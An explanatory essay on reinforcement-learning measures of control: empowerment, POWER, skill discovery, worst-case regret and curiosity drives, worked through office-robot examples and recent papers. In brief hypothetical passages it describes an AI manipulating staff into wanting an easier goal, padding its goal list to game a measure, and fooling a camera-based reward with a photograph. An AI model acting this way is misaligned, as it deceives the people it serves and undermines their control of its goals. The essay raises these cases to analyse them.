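Some changes in how we describe states affect neither measure. Suppose the robot's map divides the kitchen into ten squares and the robot lands on one of them at random whenever it enters. Its empowerment does not change, because its action has no effect on which square it lands on. The sum in the formula for V(s) doesn't change either, because the ten squares' shares add up to the kitchen's original share. If the robot can choose its square, both measures rise. If the storeroom door never sticks, the robot's one-step empowerment in the corridor rises from 2 bits to 3.70.

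Zhou and colleagues worry that designers' definitions of states will distort what an agent learns, so they propose measuring the agent's control over its own knowledge instead. For example, a Minecraft agent trying to control its surroundings might put all its resources into a fortress suited to the local forest, which would be of little use if it later moved to a desert. Knowledge of materials and building techniques would be useful in both places. Zhou and colleagues calculate empowerment over the ways the agent could combine, change or generalise the items in its library of knowledge.

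This may be a better measure of adaptability, but someone still has to decide when two items in the library count as different. An agent could fill the library with trivial variants of one technique. As a safeguard, Zhou and colleagues consider a new item for long-term storage only if it has helped with a task. The measure then depends on goals again, in this case the goals of past tasks.

### Control over the path

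In its original form, empowerment measures control over where an agent ends up but not over what happens on the way. Turner and colleagues describe two states that have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its path.

Suppose a robot spends the morning in one of two rooms and the afternoon in one of two others. In the first building, the left morning room leads only to the left afternoon room, and the right one only to the right. In the second building, each morning room leads to both afternoon rooms. The robot has 1 bit of empowerment at either horizon in both buildings. But if the left morning room and the right afternoon room each hold a reward of 1, the robot can collect only one of them in the first building and both in the second. If all four rooms have independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the most it can collect averages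 1.23 in the first building and 1.33 in the second.

Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could handle such cases by measuring control over whole paths. The first building would then have 1 bit and the second 2. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure it this way, but their switch example shows a disadvantage. With the goals responding, they count 13 paths, treating reaching the same goal at the first, second and third steps as three different outcomes. If only reaching the goal matters, these are near-duplicates. Expected reward needs no general rule about whether to count paths or endpoints, because each reward function determines which differences matter.

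Empowerment also may not converge as the horizon grows. If a robot must return to the corridor after every visit to the kitchen or the lobby, it has 1 bit of empowerment when the horizon is an odd number of steps and 0 bits when it is even. Turner and colleagues give a similar case and note that POWER, which uses a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon, always converges. With independent uniform rewards, the corridor's POWER approaches 7/12, or about 0.58, as the discount factor approaches 1. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner concludes that POWER seems to be the better measure of an agent's power. This seems right for control over the path. But someone must choose the discount factor, just as they must choose the horizon, and that choice affects how much the agent values distant options.

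### Options the agent could never find

A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and a sequence of at most 20 moves leads from any of them to any other. Someone holding a cube therefore has about 65 bits of empowerment over 20 moves, even if they don't know how to solve it. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* compares this to nudging three stars that orbit one another. The system is chaotic, so tiny pushes can lead to very different futures, but nobody can work out which push leads to which. An agent that maximised this kind of control could increase it by making the world more chaotic.

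A goal prior alone doesn't solve this problem, because average optimal value assumes the agent will find the best policy for every goal. If the goal is a particular arrangement of the cube, the formula counts the agent as reaching it. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about lotteries, where some policy chooses the winning ticket but it would be odd to say the buyer has the power to win.

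They solve this by replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Suppose, for example, that an agent first goes left or right. On the left, a huge number of actions lead to two end states, half to each. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. If each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent that knew every action could expect 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. But an agent that will never find the two rare actions can expect only 1/2 on the right, so it should go left.

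The same correction is harder to make for empowerment because its formula contains no goals, so we can't ask what the agent would do to reach one. But some methods of estimating empowerment happen to make a similar correction. Mohamed and Rezende's neural network, for example, would have to infer which moves scrambled a cube, which is nearly the same as solving it. A network that can't do this will give an estimate of empowerment that is below the true channel capacity but may be a better guide to what the agent can do.

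### Echoes and mirrors

Klyubin and colleagues originally measured how much an agent could influence its sensors. In a text-based world, an agent can influence what it sees by using a command that displays whatever it types. With ten letters, it can produce any of 26¹⁰ displays, which gives it a score of 47 bits, while a robot that controls ten light switches scores only 10 bits. A robot with a camera could similarly raise its score by standing in front of a mirror, where it can see each of its movements.

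The usual remedy is to measure control over the state of the world instead of the agent's observations. This removes the extra credit for seeing the same movement twice, in the robot's joint sensors and in the mirror. It does not fully solve the echo problem, because the text on the screen is also part of the world. The measure still counts displaying different text, which is another option that nobody wants.

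An agent with a goal prior ignores the text if none of its possible goals depend on it. But those goals must be about the world itself rather than the agent's observations. If a reward function scores camera images, a robot can earn the reward for a clean room by putting a photograph of one in front of the lens. Designers also have to give the agent a way to infer the state of the room from what it observes, since it never sees the state directly.

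### What a goal prior costs

A well-chosen goal prior can therefore give useless options no weight, give no extra credit for duplicates and count control over the path when it matters. It handles echoes if its rewards concern the world, but it needs a realistic model of the agent's abilities to handle the Rubik's cube. Someone has to supply all this information. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* suggests collecting reward functions from everyone willing to submit one, each a program that uses public data to score how good the world currently is. The essay acknowledges that people might submit false preferences to gain influence.

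Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that measures based on a family of goals can depend heavily on which goals the family contains, and that a robot could exploit this if it could influence the choice. For example, a robot rewarded for how many goals people can achieve could list ten nearly identical drinks as separate goals and keep the kettle full. These measures also give no weight to goals missing from the prior, whereas empowerment at least counts the states those goals might require, provided the designer described those states.

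Another risk is that the agent will influence which goal it receives. The office robot succeeds with probability 0.97 if it waits in the corridor, because the storeroom door sometimes sticks. It could raise this to 1 by persuading the staff to want coffee instead of something from the storeroom. An agent that maximises only its own empowerment has no such reason to change the goal, because its formula doesn't include the goal. The essay suggests limiting how quickly the goal distribution may change, for example to a certain number of bits per year. This would slow such manipulation, but also the agent's response when people really do change their minds.

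How accurate the prior needs to be depends on what the agent stands to lose. In his dissertation, Turner considers a factory robot that could break expensive equipment because its designers gave it the wrong reward function. Correcting the reward function afterwards would not repair the equipment. A crude prior can be good enough here, as Turner's experiments with automatically generated goals suggested, because most goals are easier to achieve with working equipment. The Sokoban helper needs a more accurate prior because it gives up some options whatever it does. If it does nothing, the box stays stuck in the corner, and either push permanently rules out some of the places where the person might want it. The helper needs information about the person's goal to choose which options to keep.

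## Preparing for the worst possible goal

A designer without a trustworthy prior over goals might want a guarantee that holds for any goal. Maximising information provides one, though the guarantee is about skills, which are policies an agent learns without reward and reuses once it has a task.

### Learning skills without a reward

A skill-learning agent draws a label at random from a set at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. Its policy depends on both the state and the label. Training maximises I(S; Z), the mutual information between the label Z and the states S that the agent visits. Mutual information is high when different labels lead to different states, so that an observer could guess the label from the state.

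Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, used the state in which each skill ends. If one skill always ends in the kitchen and two others always end in the lobby, the agent has only two distinct options, or 1 bit. A neural network guesses the label from the final state, and the agent's reward is

log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and p is the probability of drawing it. In a noisy grid world with 30 equally likely skills, a correct and confident guess earned about 4.9 bits, and different skills learned to go to different small areas.

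*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) made three changes in a method called DIAYN. The network guesses the label from every state the agent passes through. The agent also acts as randomly as it can while keeping its skills distinguishable, which makes them more different from one another. Finally, every skill stays equally likely to be chosen. Gregor and colleagues had let the agent learn these probabilities, and it soon practised only a handful of skills. With DIAYN, simulated robots learned to run, hop and do flips without any reward for doing so.

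*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) discusses skill discovery under the heading of empowerment. The two have similar mathematics but lead to different behaviour. A skill learner finds out what it can do from a given starting point, while an empowerment maximiser moves to a place where it can do more. In the locked storeroom, a skill learner would practise going to different corners, whereas an empowerment maximiser would have avoided getting locked in. Gregor and colleagues add that an option is useless to an agent that can't learn to use it, so an agent seeking empowerment should go where it expects to have the most control after learning.

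### The minimax theorem

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove that skill learning is the best preparation for the worst possible goal, in a specific sense. Before it knows its goal, the agent has a policy that spends a certain share of its time in each state, with later steps discounted. Call this distribution ρ. An adversary who knows ρ then picks any reward function r. The agent responds by changing its distribution to ρ*, at a total cost of

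C(ρ, r) = min over ρ* of {max over ρ⁺ of E[r under ρ⁺] − E[r under ρ*] + D(ρ*‖ρ)}

Here ρ⁺ ranges over the distributions that the agent's policies can achieve. The first two terms give the regret, the reward that the agent still misses after adapting. The last is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which stands for the cost of adapting:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s)/q(s)]

It is zero if the agent changes nothing, and large if the agent moves to states that it rarely visited before. The theorem is

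min over ρ of [max over r of C(ρ, r)] = max over p(z) of I(S; Z)

The best ρ is the average of the skills' distributions, weighted by the probabilities that maximise information. The agent can produce it by drawing a skill with those probabilities and then following that skill.

The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are the share of time it spends in each state. An agent can reach any point on the line between two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose between them. The achievable points therefore fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the best policies are the points furthest in that direction. At least one of them is a corner, and every corner is optimal for some reward function.

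For a given ρ and r, the best compromise between reward and adaptation is to multiply each state's share by 2 to the power of its reward and rescale:

ρ*(s) ∝ ρ(s) 2^r(s)

The total cost is then max over ρ⁺ of E[r under ρ⁺] − log₂ Σ ρ(s) 2^r(s). (This ρ* may be a distribution that no policy can achieve, but a standard duality argument leads to the same final result without it.)

For a chosen target policy ρ⁺, the adversary maximizes the agent's total cost with the reward function r(s) = log₂ [ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)], plus any constant. With these rewards the agent adapts all the way to the target, so its regret is zero and its total cost is D(ρ⁺‖ρ). If the target never visits some state, the formula gives that state a reward of minus infinity. With finite rewards, the adversary can bring the total cost arbitrarily close to D(ρ⁺‖ρ) by making the differences between states larger.

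The worst target is the policy that diverges most from ρ, so the agent should choose ρ to minimize the maximum divergence. Eysenbach and colleagues compare this to placing a facility so that the furthest customer is as close as possible. The smallest achievable maximum divergence equals the channel capacity, a classic result in information theory.

This follows because mutual information is the average divergence of the skills from their mean. If some policy were further from the mean than the skills in use, giving it more probability would increase the information. At the maximum, all the skills in use must therefore be equally far from the mean, and no policy can be further away. (For the same reason, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm ended with the same d(a), 1.89 bits, for all four of the office robot's actions.) The skills' average divergence from any other point is higher, so the greatest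 divergence is too.

Suppose an agent can go directly to any of three rooms and stay there. The polytope is a triangle with one corner for each room. The best skills are "stay in room 1", "stay in room 2" and "stay in room 3", which carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Each has probability 1/3, so the agent starts by choosing a room at random. If the adversary gives one room a reward of R and the others 0, the losses are as follows.

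| R | Share of time in the rewarded room after adapting | Regret | Adaptation cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.02 | 1.56 | 1.58 |

As R grows, the agent does best by adapting almost completely, and only the adaptation cost remains. If the agent had started with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the adversary would have rewarded one of the less visited rooms, and the total would have approached 2 bits.

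### What the theorem assumes

The theorem supports maximising information to prepare a policy for further learning once the agent's starting point is fixed. It doesn't support using empowerment to choose where an agent should wait, because it measures regret against the best policy available from the starting point, however bad that point is. An agent locked in the storeroom can achieve only one distribution, so it has no regret and nothing to adapt, and its worst-case loss is 0 bits. The agent with three rooms has a worst-case loss of 1.58 bits, so anyone who chose a waiting place by minimising this loss would choose the locked room.

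The match with channel capacity also depends on rewards being unlimited. If rewards in the three-room example must lie between 0 and 1, the worst total is 0.58 instead of 1.58. A limit can also change the best starting policy. Suppose a robot can either stay in the kitchen or divide its time equally between the kitchen and the lobby. The theorem recommends starting with 80% of its time in the kitchen. If the rewards of the two rooms could differ only slightly, adapting would hardly be worthwhile, and the robot would minimise its worst total by starting close to 75%.

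The least realistic assumption is about how the agent adapts. Eysenbach and colleagues show that their procedure is equivalent to one exact step of natural gradient descent applied directly to the distribution over states. A real agent changes the weights of a neural network and has to collect data to learn how each change affects where it goes. The KL divergence may also be a poor measure of difficulty. It is 1.58 bits when an agent goes from spending a third of its time in a room to spending all of it there, whether staying there is easy or takes a week of practice. Eysenbach and colleagues also interpret the KL term as protection against overfitting to a few noisy samples of the reward.

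The theorem covers rewards that depend only on the state. Designers can include rewards for actions by making the previous action part of the state, and goals about the order of events would need a record of those events. The analysis also treats each skill as a separate policy that the agent can choose freely, but skills usually share one network. DIAYN also fixes the probability of choosing each skill and rewards random actions, so the theorem does not apply exactly to DIAYN.

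The theorem also does not eliminate the goal prior entirely. An agent minimising its expected cost would choose the same ρ if it believed that the adversary would draw its target from the information-maximising skills with probabilities p(z). Maximising information therefore amounts to adopting the prior over targets that makes the expected cost as high as possible.

Ollivier found a similar link for average performance. VISR is a skill-learning method designed to maximise the information between labels and states. Ollivier proved that it also almost maximises expected reward under a "white noise" prior, in which each state's reward is an independent draw from a bell curve. The two objectives differ only in how they scale some of their variables. VISR was designed without a goal prior, but its objective is close to one that uses a prior containing no knowledge of what people want.

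### Optimal policies that the skills leave out

A simpler way to use learned skills is to try each one on the new task and keep the best. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this can fail however many labels the designer provides. Every skill that maximises information is at a corner of the polytope, so it is optimal for some goal. But in an environment with S states, there are at most S distinct skills, unless several corners happen to be equally far from the average. Any further labels only duplicate existing skills. The polytope can have as many as A^S corners, where A is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, there are up to ten distinct skills and up to about a million corners.

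Suppose a robot can press one of three buttons, each of which sends it to a random room where it stays.

| Button | Kitchen | Lobby | Storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The robot maximises information, at 0.45 bits, by using the first two buttons equally and never pressing the third. But the third button is the best one if the goal is in the storeroom, because it succeeds 20% of the time and the others only 10%. Skill learning leaves it out because its divergence from the average of the other two is only 0.06 bits. The theorem's guarantee still holds, since an agent that starts from that average could adapt to button 3 with little change.

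In practice, agents usually start from one of their learned skills rather than the average. In *Task Adaptation from Skills*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore study how much an agent must adapt from the closest skill. For button 3, this is 0.60 bits. They also point out that when several corners are equally far from the average, different sets of skills can carry the same information, even if one set includes two very similar skills. Maximising information therefore does not favour the more varied set.

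To fix this, Yang and colleagues replace KL divergence with Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. In their most thorough method, each new skill is the policy furthest from every mixture of the skills found so far. They prove that this method finds every corner, with one round of learning per corner. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) had already described a way to find all the corners, but they note that it learns more policies than necessary.

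A complete set may still be too large to learn when there are a million corners. Someone also has to define the distance between states, which Yang and colleagues say may require strong prior knowledge. A goal prior needed much the same information about similarity to handle near-duplicates.

Rewarding distance has nevertheless become common in skill learning. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes a family of methods that reward an agent for travelling as far as possible in a direction given by its label. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) reinterprets METRA, a leading example, and derives a simpler algorithm based on mutual information. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the success of one information-based method without the minimax theorem, arguing that practising varied policies helps the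 agent learn the underlying features of its environment.

### Worst-case regret over a limited set of goals

Designers can also plan for the worst case without assuming unlimited rewards or idealised learning. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider a designer who knows only that the reward function belongs to some bounded set 𝓡. The agent chooses one policy π to minimise its maximum regret:

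min over π of {max over r in 𝓡 of [max over π′ of V^π′(r) − V^π(r)]}

where V^π(r) is the expected reward of policy π under r. If the answer is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ under any reward function in the set.

Suppose the office robot never receives its order, and choosing the right room is worth 1. If it picks one of the three rooms at random, it succeeds with probability 1/3 wherever the job is, so its maximum regret is 2/3, the lowest possible. Going to the kitchen is better on average under the earlier prior, but its maximum regret is 1 because the job may be in another room. The random choice is better on average only if the true probability of the kitchen is below 1/3.

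The two standards nearly agree if the order arrives with time left for one move. Waiting in the corridor then has a maximum regret of only 0.1, due to the sticking door, and is also the best choice under most priors. Whether to plan for the worst case or the average matters most when the agent has to commit before it learns the goal.

Another worst-case standard, maximin, maximises the lowest reward instead of minimising the highest regret. Suppose room Y gives a reward of 10 under the first goal and room Z gives 1 under the second, with no other rewards. The maximin agent goes to Z ten times out of eleven, which earns it 0.91 on average under either goal but loses 9.09 under the first. The agent that minimises maximum regret goes to Y ten times out of eleven and loses 0.91 on average under either goal. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because a policy has regret only if another policy would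 have done better under the same goal.

Maximin can also fail to recognise useful preparation. *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for building a set of policies from which an agent will choose once it learns its reward function. Each round finds the reward function on which the current set does worst, among those whose squared rewards add up to at most 1, and adds the best policy for it. The paper proves that when policies are distributions over d states, no set can guarantee more than −1/√d. With three freely reachable rooms, the limit is −0.58, because the reward function can make all three rooms equally bad. A single policy that divides its time equally between the rooms reaches this limit. A set with one policy for each room does no better by this standard, although it earns 1 instead of 1/3 when one room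 has a reward of 1 and the others have none.

Preparing for the worst case doesn't always reduce average performance. Zahavy and colleagues tested their sets of policies on 500 random reward functions in a grid world where the agent collected or avoided objects. To reach an average reward of 0.1, their method needed four policies, while two simpler methods needed seven and nine. One trained policies on random rewards, and the other trained a policy for each type of object. The worst-case method probably did well because each round targeted a weakness in the existing set. The test rewards were spread evenly in all directions, so the experiment can't show how the method compares with using a good prior that favours some goals.

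A worst-case standard needs no probabilities, but it is very sensitive to which goals are on the list. Suppose someone adds a far-fetched goal that gives a reward of 1,000 for being in the lobby. The robot that minimises maximum regret will go to the lobby about 99.9% of the time, however unlikely that goal is. A robot that maximises expected reward and assigns the goal a probability of one in a million will still go to the kitchen. The designer using a worst-case standard therefore still has to judge roughly which goals are too improbable to include.

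Planning for the worst is most reasonable when someone will choose the goal in response to the agent's preparation, as an attacker might. It also makes sense when the probabilities of different goals are little better than guesses, the possible losses are serious, and the designer can put a credible limit on the rewards. But an agent that gets similar orders every day has evidence about which goals are likely, and ignoring that evidence would usually lower its reward.

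A designer can also shorten the list by asking questions. Regan and Boutilier use simple ones, such as whether the reward for an action in a certain state is at least some number *b*, and choose those that could reduce the maximum regret the most. If the staff tell the office robot that the job is not in the storeroom, its maximum regret falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If they tell it that the job is there, its regret falls to zero.

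## Curiosity and other drives that need no goal

An agent that doesn't know how its world works can't compute its empowerment, because the formula requires the probability of every outcome of every action. Guessing doesn't help much, because if the agent assumes that an untried action is equally likely to lead anywhere, it predicts the same outcomes for all untried actions, and the mutual information between action and outcome is zero. The agent would estimate that it has no control in a place it has never visited, so it would have no reason to go there. It needs some other reason to explore, and researchers have proposed several that require no goal.

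### What each drive maximises

One of the simplest is to reward an agent for prediction error, an idea that goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. If p̂(s′|s,a) is the probability that the agent's model gave to the state it has just reached, its reward is

−log₂ p̂(s′|s,a)

An outcome that the model considered certain earns nothing, and one with a probability of 1/16 earns 4 bits.

Information gain counts a surprise only to the extent that it teaches the agent something. Let Θ stand for everything the agent doesn't know about how its world works. The information it expects from an action is

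I(S′; Θ | s,a) = H(S′ | s,a) − H(S′ | s,a,Θ)

H(S′ | s,a) is the agent's uncertainty about the next state, which equals its expected prediction error. H(S′ | s,a,Θ) is the noise, or the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew exactly how its world worked. Information gain is the difference between the two, so expected prediction error is information gain plus noise. Like information gain, empowerment is a mutual information with the next state, but it uses the agent's action in place of Θ.

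An agent can also maximise state entropy, the entropy of the distribution of states it visits. State entropy is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, study an agent that seeks variety in its actions as well. It maximises the entropy of its future paths, which is the expected value of

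Σ γᵗ [H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ,aₜ)]

H(A | sₜ) measures how varied the agent's choices are in state sₜ, and H(S′ | sₜ,aₜ) measures how unpredictable the next state is after action aₜ. The designer chooses β, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set to zero in their simulations.

They compare it with active inference, a theory of behaviour in which an agent minimises its expected free energy. For a single action, this is

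G(a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) log₂ [p(s′|s,a) / p*(s′)] + average of H(O | s′)

The distribution p* gives higher probabilities to states that the agent prefers. Risk measures how far the predicted states differ from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about the observation O that would remain even if the agent knew the true state. This drive needs no goal only if p* is almost flat. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made all states equally preferred except those in which the agent has run out of energy.

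Knowledge-seeking agents are theoretical agents that start out knowing almost nothing. They consider every environment that a computer program could simulate, give more weight to simpler programs, and plan for a whole lifetime. Orseau proposed the original version in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. Unlike AIXI, an idealised reward maximiser, it needs no teacher to define its rewards. In effect, it maximises total prediction error. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced prediction error with information gain in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*.

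### A screen, a hall and a locked door

Suppose a robot is in a hall of 25 cells, where it can stay or move in four directions. In an alcove off the hall, a screen shows one of 16 patterns at random at every step, and the robot can only stay or leave. There is also a locked door with a key beside it. At the door, the robot can stay, leave or try the key. The key fits with probability 1/2, and the room behind the door has nine cells. The robot knows all of this and is uncertain only about whether the key fits.

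| Bits per step | At the screen | In the hall | At the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4 | 0 | 1, on the first try |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 1, on the first try |
| Path entropy with β = 0 | 1 | 2.32 | 1.58 |
| Expected free energy compared with the hall (lower is better) | +4 | 0 | −1, on the first try |
| One-step empowerment | 1 | 2.32 | 1.17 |

A robot that maximises prediction error will stay forever at a screen showing random patterns, because it can never learn to predict the next one. Orseau's entropy-seeking agent does the same. Some designers avoid this by rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions. At the screen, the predictions soon stop improving, so the reward ends.

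A robot that maximises information gain tries the key. If it didn't yet know that the screen was random, it would also look at the screen, but not for long. For a single pixel that might be white any fraction of the time, the first look gives the robot about 0.28 bits of information on that fraction, and each look after the first hundred gives less than 0.01. Once the robot has tried the key, it has nothing left to learn, so it has no reason to prefer one place to another.

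The behaviour of a robot that maximises state entropy depends on what counts as a state. If a state is whatever the robot can see from its position, the hall has 25 states and the alcove has 16, so the robot would spend 39% of its time watching static. If the alcove had 1,000 patterns instead, the robot would spend 98% of its time there. If a state describes the whole building, the patterns change whether or not the robot is watching, so it has no particular reason to visit the alcove. In either case it tries the key, because the room would add nine cells.

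The robot that maximises path entropy does best in the hall, where it can choose from five actions, the most available. It gains nothing by entering the room behind the door, which would offer the same five. If pushing against a wall counts as an action, as it does in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's simulations, the robot also has five actions in the three-walled alcove, which is then as good as the hall. With β = 1, the static on the screen adds to path entropy, and the robot gets about 4 bits per step by staying there.

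If the robot minimises expected free energy with flat preferences, it avoids the screen, because the static adds 4 bits of ambiguity. It tries the key first, because the uncertain result lowers risk by 1 bit. After that, any slight preference in p* decides where it goes. But if the designer treats the pattern of static as part of the state and makes all patterns equally preferred, the static lowers risk by 4 bits instead of raising ambiguity, and the robot goes to the screen.

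A robot that maximises one-step empowerment stays in the hall and never finds out whether the key fits. Knowing this would raise its average empowerment at the door from 1.17 to 1.29 bits, which is still much less than it has in the hall. A longer horizon could change this by counting the nine extra cells.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter prove that their information-seeking agent does not treat noise as information, so it would try the key. They also prove that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which would help if a later task required one of those actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that such an agent never has to decide when to stop exploring and start collecting rewards, because its only purpose is to explore.

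The agent also avoids inescapable traps, but I think this only partly resembles the caution an agent needs while waiting for a task. If a library's door locked behind anyone who entered, and the library held more to learn than the rest of the building, an information-seeking robot would have good reason to go in. It would then be unable to leave when the staff arrived with a task for it elsewhere.

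### Three drives in one simulation

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tested path entropy, expected free energy and empowerment in a grid of 25 cells with food in two opposite corners. Every step uses 1 unit of the agent's energy, and finding food restores 15, up to a maximum of 30. The agent dies when its energy runs out. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent can check a corner only by going there.

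The path-entropy agent explored most of the grid when it had plenty of energy and headed for food when it was running low. It moved between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps. An active-inference agent with similarly random choices and a comparable lifespan did so only 3.8 times. When the researchers made the active-inference agent's choices less random, it lived longer but hardly left one corner.

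The empowerment agent also stayed near one food source. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the agent looked only five steps ahead and the sources are eight steps apart. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged that a ten-step horizon would take too much computation. Path entropy and expected free energy are easier to plan with, because an agent can calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Empowerment can't be calculated this way, so the agent has to consider whole sequences of actions.

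The path-entropy agent avoided starvation even though it received no reward for staying alive. The researchers gave a dead agent only one action, "stay", so it had no more path entropy to gain. If a dead agent could still have chosen among five actions that did nothing, dying would not have reduced its path entropy. So the agent's self-preservation depends on how its designers describe death, much as the robot's interest in the screen depended on how they described its states and actions.

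None of the agents received a task afterwards, so the experiment shows where each drive leads an agent but not how well it prepares the agent for a later task.

### Exploring once for every possible goal

A mathematical argument supports exploring widely before a task arrives. Jin and colleagues let an agent explore without rewards, then have it plan for any given reward function using only the data it has collected. For each state and each step of an episode, their algorithm sets a practice reward, given only for being in that state at that step, and learns policies for getting there. It then gathers data by choosing among these policies at random and taking random actions on arrival.

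The agent can safely ignore states that are very hard to reach. With S states, H steps per episode and an acceptable shortfall of ε, it ignores any state that no policy reaches at a given step with a probability of more than

δ = ε / (2SH²)

There are S × H combinations of state and step, and missing one reduces the reward by at most H, so ignoring all of them reduces it by at most S × H × H × δ = ε/2. For example, with 100 states, 20 steps and an acceptable shortfall of 1 out of a maximum reward of 20, δ is 1 in 80,000.

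When ε is small, the algorithm needs roughly H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, where A is the number of actions. The lower bound given earlier is S²AH²/ε², so a better algorithm might reduce the dependence on H but not on S or A. The S² is there because the agent has to learn how likely each of S next states is after each action in each of S states. If it knew the reward function, it would only need to learn how good the next state is on average, which is a single number for each state and action.

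This result supports some drives more than others. Jin and colleagues show that an agent with the highest possible state entropy would collect similarly useful data, although an earlier algorithm for approximating this needs a number of episodes that grows with S⁵. An agent that maximises prediction error has no such guarantee in a world with a noisy screen, because it may keep watching the screen and never see the rest of the building. If an agent that maximises empowerment stays in the hall, it won't learn whether the key fits.

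The result doesn't show where the office robot should wait for its orders, because the model resets the world after every episode. But the robot could use what it learned while exploring to compute each room's empowerment or average optimal value. Where nothing resets, an agent that cares only about information may use up things it will need later. For example, it might empty the building's only fire extinguisher to find out whether it works.

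### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2025) compares how people and agents explore Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, build tools, find food and water, and fight off attackers. When a player dies, the game restarts on a new map. The researchers analysed the play of 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, who had up to 20 minutes and saw no score or objective. They also trained 13 agents on each type of reward, for a million steps per agent. One reward was for novelty as a form of information gain, another was for state entropy, and a third was for achievements in the game, such as collecting a new material.

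Adults explored best, scoring higher than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure. The agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance. In both people and agents, state entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers suggest that exploration may be better guided by novelty early on and by control later.

In the preprint, people who made more progress had higher state entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. In the version published in PNAS on November 4, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) reported that all three measures correlated with progress in both children and adults, though information gain correlated less strongly in children.

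These correlations don't show that people were pursuing entropy or empowerment, or that they would have done better by pursuing them more. Achievements in Crafter mark changes that players can bring about, so a player who earns more of them will tend to have visited more kinds of states and learned more ways to affect the game. Skill at the game could raise all of these numbers even if none of the drives were responsible.

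Empowerment may also have kept rising partly because of how the researchers calculated it. They estimated it from each player's own experience, assuming that untried actions had random results, and added it up over all states. The total therefore tends to rise as players learn what their actions do, whether or not they are seeking control. Entropy grows more slowly because it is logarithmic. A player who doubles the number of equally visited states adds only 1 bit of entropy but could double total empowerment.

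The agents provide better evidence about whether a drive helps, because the researchers chose the agents' rewards. Agents rewarded for achievements did better than those with intrinsic rewards on most measures of exploration, which is unsurprising because most of those measures were based on achievements. The agents trained to maximise state entropy reached less of it than the other trained agents, so their poor results may reflect the training method more than the drive. No agent was trained to maximise empowerment, so the study doesn't test whether that would help.

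Children may also explore by setting goals for themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often ("I need meat!") also made more progress, with a correlation of 0.8. Lidayan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and say it needs confirmation in a larger sample.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether free exploration helps with later tasks. They put 13 agents, all based on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent controlled a body through text commands for 30 hours. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared the agent's working context, but the agent kept its notes. Its instructions gave it no task and described it as naturally curious and easily bored.

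The agents climbed hills, built towers, bowled with the rock and ran experiments. One lost its ring in the ocean and built a heart out of blocks as a memorial. Another never learned to jump onto a platform, but in each of 25 consecutive sessions it drew a new figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat.

The researchers then gave these agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 otherwise identical agents that had never seen the island.

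| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 agents | 2 of 13 agents |
| Put objects on the highest peak | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto that peak from the ground | 3 agents failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

If experience made no difference to the first task, a gap of eight agents to two or larger would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

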